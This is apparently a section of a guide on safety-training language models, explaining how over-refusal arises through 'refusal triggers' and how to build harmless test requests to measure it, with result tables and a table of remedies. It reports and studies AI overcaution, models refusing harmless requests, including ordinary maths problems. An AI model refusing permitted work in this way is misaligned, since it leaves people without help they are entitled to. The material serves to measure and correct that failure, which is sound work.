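### Testing for refusal triggers

Each category also needs harmless test requests to catch over-refusal, which rose in the experiments with Bianchi and colleagues' data, STAR-1 and Egida. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how over-refusal arises.

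Xue and colleagues give the example of a request for help with creating a fake testimonial video, in which actors endorse a product as if they were real customers. Only the deception is harmful, but the training example pairs the whole request with a refusal, without indicating which words made it harmful. The model may therefore also learn to refuse prompts that contain "Can you help me", "create a video" or a mention of endorsing a product. Xue and colleagues call these harmless parts refusal triggers.

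To test the idea, they had GPT-4o write harmless versions of the training requests, much as Wang and colleagues did for STAR-1. A request about breaking into a locked filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening a filing cabinet and retrieving documents legally. They kept only versions that GPT-4o would answer, then made three further versions of each, increasingly unlike the original. The last version of the filing-cabinet request is only about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

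The table shows the percentage of these harmless requests refused by a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. In the last column, refusals made up one-fifth of the training weight and harmless instructions made up the rest.

| Harmless test requests | Before safety training | Trained on refusals only | Refusals at one-fifth weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training request with the harm removed | 3.6 | 100 | 71.4 |
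| Same content, new wording | 3.2 | 100 | 70.6 |
| One detail dropped | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 |
| Several details dropped | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 |

The middle column is weak evidence about triggers, because the model refused almost everything, including 96 per cent of the vaguest requests. The last column is better evidence, because refusals fell from 71 to 45 per cent as the requests became less like the training data. That fall would be expected if the model had tied refusal to the requests' harmless content.

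Xue and colleagues then used 248 of the harmless versions, paired with helpful answers, as training data and compared them with about 22,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions. On the hard part of OR-Bench, the model refused 59 per cent of harmless prompts after training with the 248 examples and almost 100 per cent after training with Alpaca. The attack success rate on SORRY-Bench was 8 per cent with the 248 examples and 1.4 per cent with Alpaca.

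The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the matched examples. The model trained with Alpaca also refused 96 per cent of school mathematics problems, which is very unusual for a model trained on thousands of ordinary instructions. Other teams have used Alpaca without this problem, so the weighting or another training choice may be the cause. Xue and colleagues also counted refusals by searching for set phrases, the method that did poorly in Xie and colleagues' comparison of judges. Matched examples look like an efficient but incomplete remedy, since 59 per cent is still far above the 17 per cent that the model refused before safety training.

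The same method gives a developer an over-refusal test for each category. For self-harm, the developer would take about 50 of the training requests, have a model remove the harm from each, and have people confirm that the results are harmless. A second set of harmless requests on the same subject, written from scratch, shows whether over-refusal extends beyond the wording of the training data. One might ask how to support a friend who is leaving hospital after a suicide attempt. Comparing refusal rates before and after safety training then shows in which categories the model has become overcautious. The developer should keep the test requests out of any later training. Small samples limit this test too, because a model that refuses none of 50 requests could still have a true refusal rate of up to 6 per cent.

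### From symptoms to remedies

| Symptom | Likely causes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One category has a high unsafe rate | Too few examples, harder test requests, a disputed policy or an unreliable judge | Retest with new requests and check the judge by hand; if the weakness remains and the policy is clear, add examples like the requests that failed |
| Unsafe rates are high in all categories under one attack style | The training data has few or no examples of that style | Add examples in that style from several categories, along with harmless requests in the same style |
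| The model refuses harmless requests in one category | Refusal has become tied to harmless wording in that category's examples | Add harmless versions of those examples with helpful replies, then measure the attack success rate again |
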